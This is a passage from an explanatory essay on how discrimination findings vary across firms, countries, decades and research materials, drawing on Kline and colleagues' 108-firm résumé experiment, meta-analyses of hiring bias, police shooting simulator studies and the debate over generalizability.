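Sampling error makes the estimated gaps for individual firms vary more than the true gaps do. Kline and colleagues therefore subtracted the average squared standard error from the variance of the 108 estimates, which gave a τ of 1.9 points. As a check, they sent the applications in five waves and measured how well a firm's gap in one wave predicted its gap in another. Sampling errors in different waves are unrelated, so only real differences between firms can make one wave predict another. This method gave a τ of 1.7 points, and a similar comparison between states gave 1.8.

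| Comparison | Average gap | Standard deviation between firms | p-value for "no firm disfavours the first group" | p-value for "no firm disfavours the second group" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 2.1 points | 1.9 points | 1.00 | under 0.01 |
| Men's and women's names | 0.0 points | 2.7 points | under 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Under 40 and over 40 | 0.6 points | 1.0 points | 0.22 | 0.02 |

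Kline and colleagues found no evidence that any of the 108 firms favours Black names (the p-value for the hypothesis that none does is 1.00). They conclude that all the firms probably either favour white names or treat the two alike. If the racial gaps followed a normal curve, about 13% of the firms, or 14, would favour Black names.

A non-significant result can't by itself establish that no firms favoured Black names. The standard error for a single firm was probably between 1.5 and 2 points, so a firm that favoured Black names by one point would be hard to detect. By a rough calculation, even if the normal curve were right, a simple version of the test would have found evidence of such firms less than 20% of the time. But a p-value as high as 1.00 is informative. It means the lowest estimates were no lower than chance would produce, which would happen only about one time in twenty if the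 normal curve were right.

An average of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9 also fit a lopsided distribution in which most firms have small gaps, a few have large ones and none has a negative gap. If the distribution were exponential, for example, a p-value that high would occur about one time in four. When Kline and colleagues estimated the shape directly, they found mild discrimination at most firms and very large gaps at a few, with the worst fifth responsible for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average and standard deviation are therefore not enough to work out how many employers are biased in the unexpected direction. The formula above gives a range of −1.6 to 5.8 points for another large firm, but the lower end is probably wrong.

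The experiment also tested how well a result carries over to other places and industries. The gap's standard deviation between states was only 0.8 points, and almost none of that variation remained after accounting for which firms were hiring in each state. But industry explained more than half of the variation between firms. So a gap at a company's Ohio branches is a good guide to the gap at its Texas branches, but a poor guide to the gap at a company in another industry. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, and they expect to be right about at least 22. The car trade, general merchandise stores, and restaurants and bars were overrepresented among the 23.

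These firms look more similar to the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment when the gap is measured in percentage points than when it is measured as a ratio. The gap of 2.1 points is about two thirds of the older 3.2, but white names received only 9% more contacts from these firms, compared with 50% more callbacks in the older experiment. The large firms replied to three times as large a share of applicants, and the same gap is a smaller ratio when reply rates are higher. Quillian, Heath and colleagues (2019), in *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?*, prefer the ratio for this reason. Reply rates of 45% and 40% give the same gap as rates of 9% and 4%, but they consider the second pair much stronger discrimination.

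The higher reply rate cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Do black lives matter to employers?*, researchers sent applications in Boston and Philadelphia from people who had worked in policing, firefighting or code enforcement. Before the killing of George Floyd in 2020, employers replied to 24.5% of white applicants and 17.9% of Black applicants. These rates are close to those at the 108 firms, but the 6.6-point gap is three times as large, so the kind of employer or applicant must also matter.

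### Biases that cancel out

Tests found that some of the 108 firms favoured men and others favoured women, but the average gender gap was almost exactly zero. Its standard error was 0.3 points, so it would easily pass an equivalence test for a gap of one point. The standard deviation of the gap across firms was 2.7 points, larger than for race. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men.

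Kline and colleagues found that the gender gaps were spread roughly evenly around zero. If the gaps followed a normal curve, their average size, regardless of direction, would be about 2.2 points, as large as the average racial gap. A woman applying for a job at a wholesaler and a man applying at a clothing shop could both be right to suspect bias, even though a national average would show none.

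Someone who replicated this experiment only in clothing shops would probably report bias against men, and someone who used only wholesalers would probably report the opposite. The two reports would look like a failed replication, but each could be correct about the employers it tested. For the same reason, a finding of no bias on average doesn't show that any particular employer is fair. An equivalence test on the average shows only that the gains and losses nearly balance across the whole sample, which matters to an applicant who applies everywhere.

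Ordinary correspondence studies can't detect this, because they usually send each employer only two or four applications. If one employer replies only to the man and another replies only to the woman, they might have opposite biases or no bias. Researchers need repeated decisions from the same employer or, in a vignette experiment, from the same participant.

Biases can cancel within a sample in other ways. At the 108 firms, a woman's name raised the contact rate by 0.7 points for white applicants and lowered it by 0.7 points for Black applicants. The difference of 1.4 points is statistically significant, but it was one of eight such comparisons. A joint test of all eight gave a p-value of 0.065, so the difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

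### Other countries and other decades

Quillian, Heath and colleagues combined 97 field experiments on hiring from nine countries in Europe and North America. In the countries with the most discrimination, white natives received nearly twice as many callbacks as nonwhite applicants, and in those with the least, about 25% more. France had the highest ratio of white to nonwhite callbacks, about a third above the ratio in the United States. The ranking of the other countries is uncertain because the estimates for Belgium, Norway and Germany come from three to five studies each.

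*Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (2017) used 24 American experiments conducted since 1989 to examine change over time. On average, white applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap for Black applicants did not change over 25 years, but there was modest evidence that the gap for Latino applicants shrank.

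Quillian and Lee (2022), in *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities*, extended the analysis to 90 studies in six countries, with about 174,000 applications. The pooled ratio barely changed, rising by 0.01% a year. Quillian called this lack of change on average the "biggest takeaway" (Northwestern University, *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem*, 2023). But that average, too, combines different trends. Discrimination fell in France, from a very high level, and there was some evidence of a rise in the Netherlands. The ratio for applicants of Middle Eastern and North African origin was about 40% higher after 2000 than in the 1990s.

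A finding of "no change" means that no trend was detected, so the precision of the estimate matters. After Quillian and Lee controlled for differences between studies, the pooled ratio rose by 0.37% a year, which was not significant. Over 30 years, a rise of that size would turn a ratio of 1.36 into 1.52. A fall of 0.5% a year would take it from 1.36 to 1.20 in 25 years, which applicants would notice. A trend can therefore look flat on a graph and still be compatible with a meaningful change.

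The preprint *Millions of Decisions* seems to contradict these results. It combines over 400 estimates of discrimination against Black Americans, based on 242 million decisions between 1910 and 2025. The average correlation between race and treatment was 0.87 from 1910 to 1964, 0.18 from 1965 to 1999, and 0.03 in the 21st century.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each project pools. Quillian and Lee compare one kind of decision, a reply to a job application, and their American data begin in 1985. They say that discrimination in the United States fell before then, during the 1960s and early 1970s. The preprint covers many kinds of decision, including hiring, lending and police searches, as well as survey answers on topics such as approval of interracial marriage. Its early evidence must predate modern résumé experiments, and most of its 242 million decisions must come from records,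 because no experiment could supply that many. The fall from 0.87 to 0.03 is therefore partly a comparison between different kinds of evidence.

A large fall in discrimination after the 1964 Civil Rights Act is still very plausible, since many institutions had openly excluded Black people until then. It is less clear whether discrimination kept falling after the 1980s. The preprint's correlation for 1965 to 1999 was 0.18. In a résumé study, that would mean white applicants got about four times as many callbacks as Black applicants if the overall callback rate was 8%, and nearly twice as many if it was 25%. In the experiments since 1989, white applicants got an average of 36% more callbacks, so the preprint's figure can't describe callbacks at the end of its period. A steep fall before the experiments began, followed by little change in hiring, would fit both sets of results.

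### The meaning of "one in 1,111 decisions"

The preprint estimates that, in the 21st century, anti-Black discrimination "explains one out of every 1,111 decisions". The figure appears to be the square of the correlation, since 0.03² is 0.0009, or about 1/1,111. But a squared correlation is a share of variance, not a share of decisions.

Suppose officials decide 2,000 applications, 1,000 from white people and 1,000 from Black people, and approve half of them. With two equal groups and evenly split outcomes, the correlation between race and approval equals the gap between the approval rates, so a correlation of 0.03 is a gap of 3 percentage points. Officials would approve 515 white applicants and 485 Black applicants. If the bias consists of refusing Black applicants whom officials would have approved had they been white, it changed 30 decisions, or one in 67 of all decisions and one in 33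 of those about Black applicants. At a rate of one in 1,111 decisions, it would have changed fewer than two.

The correlation itself may be sound, and it conflicts less with the hiring experiments than it seems to. At a callback rate of 8%, a correlation of 0.03 corresponds to a gap of 1.6 points, with white applicants getting about 23% more callbacks. A callback ratio of 1.36 at the same callback rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.045, and the 2.1-point gap at the 108 firms corresponds to about 0.024. These effects are similar in size, though readers may disagree about whether they are small or serious.

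### Different tests of the same hypothesis

Studies done in different places and years usually differ in their materials too, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in results. *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020) isolated the effect of materials. Fifteen research teams independently designed studies to answer the same five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit cognition. The organisers randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the versions. This made the participants similar across versions, so real differences between the results had to come from the materials.

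For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the most consistent results, the standardised effects ranged from −0.37 to 0.26. If each team had run and published only its own study, readers would have seen contradictory findings and might have attributed the differences to the participants or the date.

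Some of the materials may have been poor tests of the hypothesis, and sampling error widens any range, but capable researchers had judged each version suitable before they saw any data. A range of that width suggests that true effects varied between versions with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. If a single experiment with 10,000 participants finds an effect of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.02, the effect is clearly established for that version. The likely range for the true effect in another reasonable version is still about −0.2 to 0.6.

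### Buttons and simulators

Research on police shootings has a similar conflict between methods. In the tasks that the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues developed, participants see pictures of armed and unarmed men and press a button marked "shoot" or "don't shoot". *The Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016) summarises research showing that both police officers and civilians were consistently quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men. The evidence on errors was less consistent. One group found that officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, though the difference shrank with practice, while Correll and colleagues found no racial bias in officers' errors.

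Practice may not reduce officers' racial bias when they are under pressure. CU Boulder's *Psychologists explore cops' decision to shoot* (2021) reports an experiment in which practice on a shooting task reduced racial bias, but the benefit disappeared when participants also had to use their working memory for something else.

James and colleagues argued that pressing a button is too unlike a real encounter. In the button task, participants press a button whether or not they choose to shoot, whereas an officer who holds fire does nothing. The pictures also leave out movement and behaviour, although the law lets officers shoot only at an immediate threat, not at everyone who holds a weapon. The researchers therefore tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, in a simulator. The officers used real handguns that fired infrared light, and responded to films of actors in scenes such as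 traffic stops and robberies.

EBP Society's *Critical review reverse racism effect* reports that officers in a study by James and colleagues took 200 milliseconds longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and were three times less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. The same officers had shown a strong association between Black people and weapons on an Implicit Association Test. James and colleagues suggested that officers may hold back because they fear the consequences of shooting a Black suspect.

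The sample is less informative than its 1,517 recorded responses suggest. Each officer saw at most ten scenes with a Black suspect, who was armed in five of them. The team ran short of scenes with Black suspects and used twice as many white suspects as Black ones in the second half. If the white suspects' scenes happened to look more dangerous, officers would have shot faster in them for that reason, and testing more officers would not fix this. Only 58 of the 80 officers completed all four sessions, mostly because of transfers off patrol. The tests took place in 2012 and 2013, before the shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, so the results may not apply to officers today.

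Critics also objected to the name, including Roussell, Henne and colleagues (2019) in their rejoinder, *Impossibility of a "Reverse Racism" Effect*. James, James and Vila (2020) withdrew the term in *The reverse racism effect*, a correction to their article, and said that "The Counter Bias Effect" would have been better. The correction does not address whether the result is right.

A later experiment, *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, tested 659 Milwaukee officers with films and realistic handguns. Officers were more likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects by mistake than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects did not behave antagonistically. Because this bias appeared in another realistic simulator, realism alone can't explain why James and colleagues' results differ from those of button tasks.

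The suspects' behaviour may be part of the explanation. In the Spokane study, the scenes with unarmed suspects were designed to seem threatening at first, so they may have resembled the antagonistic scenes in which the Milwaukee officers showed no racial difference. That could explain why the Spokane officers showed no bias against Black suspects, but not why they showed a bias in the opposite direction. A more decisive test would be to film every scene twice from the same script, once with a Black actor and once with a white one, and have the same officers do both the simulator and the button task. Even that would not test the earlier decision to stop someone.

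### Yarkoni's argument

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) that researchers often state their conclusions more broadly than their statistical tests justify. The claim that employers discriminate against women, for example, covers many employers, jobs, names and years, but the test usually treats only the participants as a sample and everything else as fixed. Its p-value and confidence interval therefore apply to new participants who see the same names, do the same task and live in similar circumstances. Using that interval to support the broad claim understates the uncertainty, often by a lot.

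In principle, the remedy is to treat the task, the setting and every other feature the claim generalises over as a separate source of error, as with the names in a résumé study. Adding participants cannot reduce this error.

Dozens of laboratories repeated an experiment in which describing a criminal's face made people worse at recognising it, and all of them used the same video. Yarkoni argued that their average, though very precise, measured the effect for that video and gave little evidence about faces in general. A close replication can show that the original result was not a fluke, but it can't support a claim that goes beyond what the original study tested.

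In *There Is No Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Daniël Lakens and two co-authors replied that scientists do not need to sample from every possible setting before they state a general theory. They can propose the theory, test its predictions in new settings and revise it when a prediction fails. They also objected that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a concept such as prejudice, so researchers have nothing to sample from.

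The second objection is right about methods but not about everything else. No list of all possible tests of racial bias exists, so a τ for methods will always depend on which ones researchers happened to try. But birth records list first names, and Kline and colleagues could choose their firms from the Fortune 500. For features like names and firms, researchers can define a population, sample it and report the variation. The first objection describes a reasonable way to do science, provided that people treat the broad claim as untested until someone has tried it elsewhere, which they rarely do in public debate about bias.

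Some studies do not need to generalise. Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that an experiment may aim only to show that something can happen. Bertrand and Mullainathan's result is enough to refute the claim that no American employer in 2001 treated applicants differently because of their names. It takes much more evidence to say how common this was, or whether it still happens.

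McShane and colleagues suggest addressing the same problem by having the laboratories in a large replication project deliberately vary the materials. A broad claim becomes much more credible if the effect hardly changes. If it changes a lot, researchers can find out which feature of the materials matters.

### Stating the limits in advance

Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed in *Constraints on Generality* (2017) that every empirical article should state the people, materials and procedures to which its authors expect the result to apply. Those authors would also name the features they think are necessary for the result and accept that other features should not matter. If a replication changed one of those other features and failed, the original authors could not easily blame the change.

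For the experiment on 108 firms, a statement might read:

When people apply online for entry-level jobs at very large American companies, we expect the companies, on average, to contact applicants with distinctively Black names less often than those with distinctively white names. We expect this gap in any region and, over the next few years, at most of the same companies. We do not expect it to be the same size at every company. We have no evidence about small employers, senior posts, less distinctive names or decisions after the first contact.

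A replicator can test each sentence. A new experiment at the same companies in other counties should find a similar average, and if it didn't, that would be evidence against the original claim. An experiment with small family firms would test whether the finding extends further, so a null result there wouldn't contradict the original claim.

Authors may set the limits of a result too narrowly, to protect themselves from failed replications, or leave them vague. Journals can discourage this by requiring the title and abstract to keep to the same limits. If an author says that a result applies only to one university's students, the title and abstract should not claim a finding about people in general. Readers can check older articles in the same way by rewriting the main claim to include the actual participants, materials and year.
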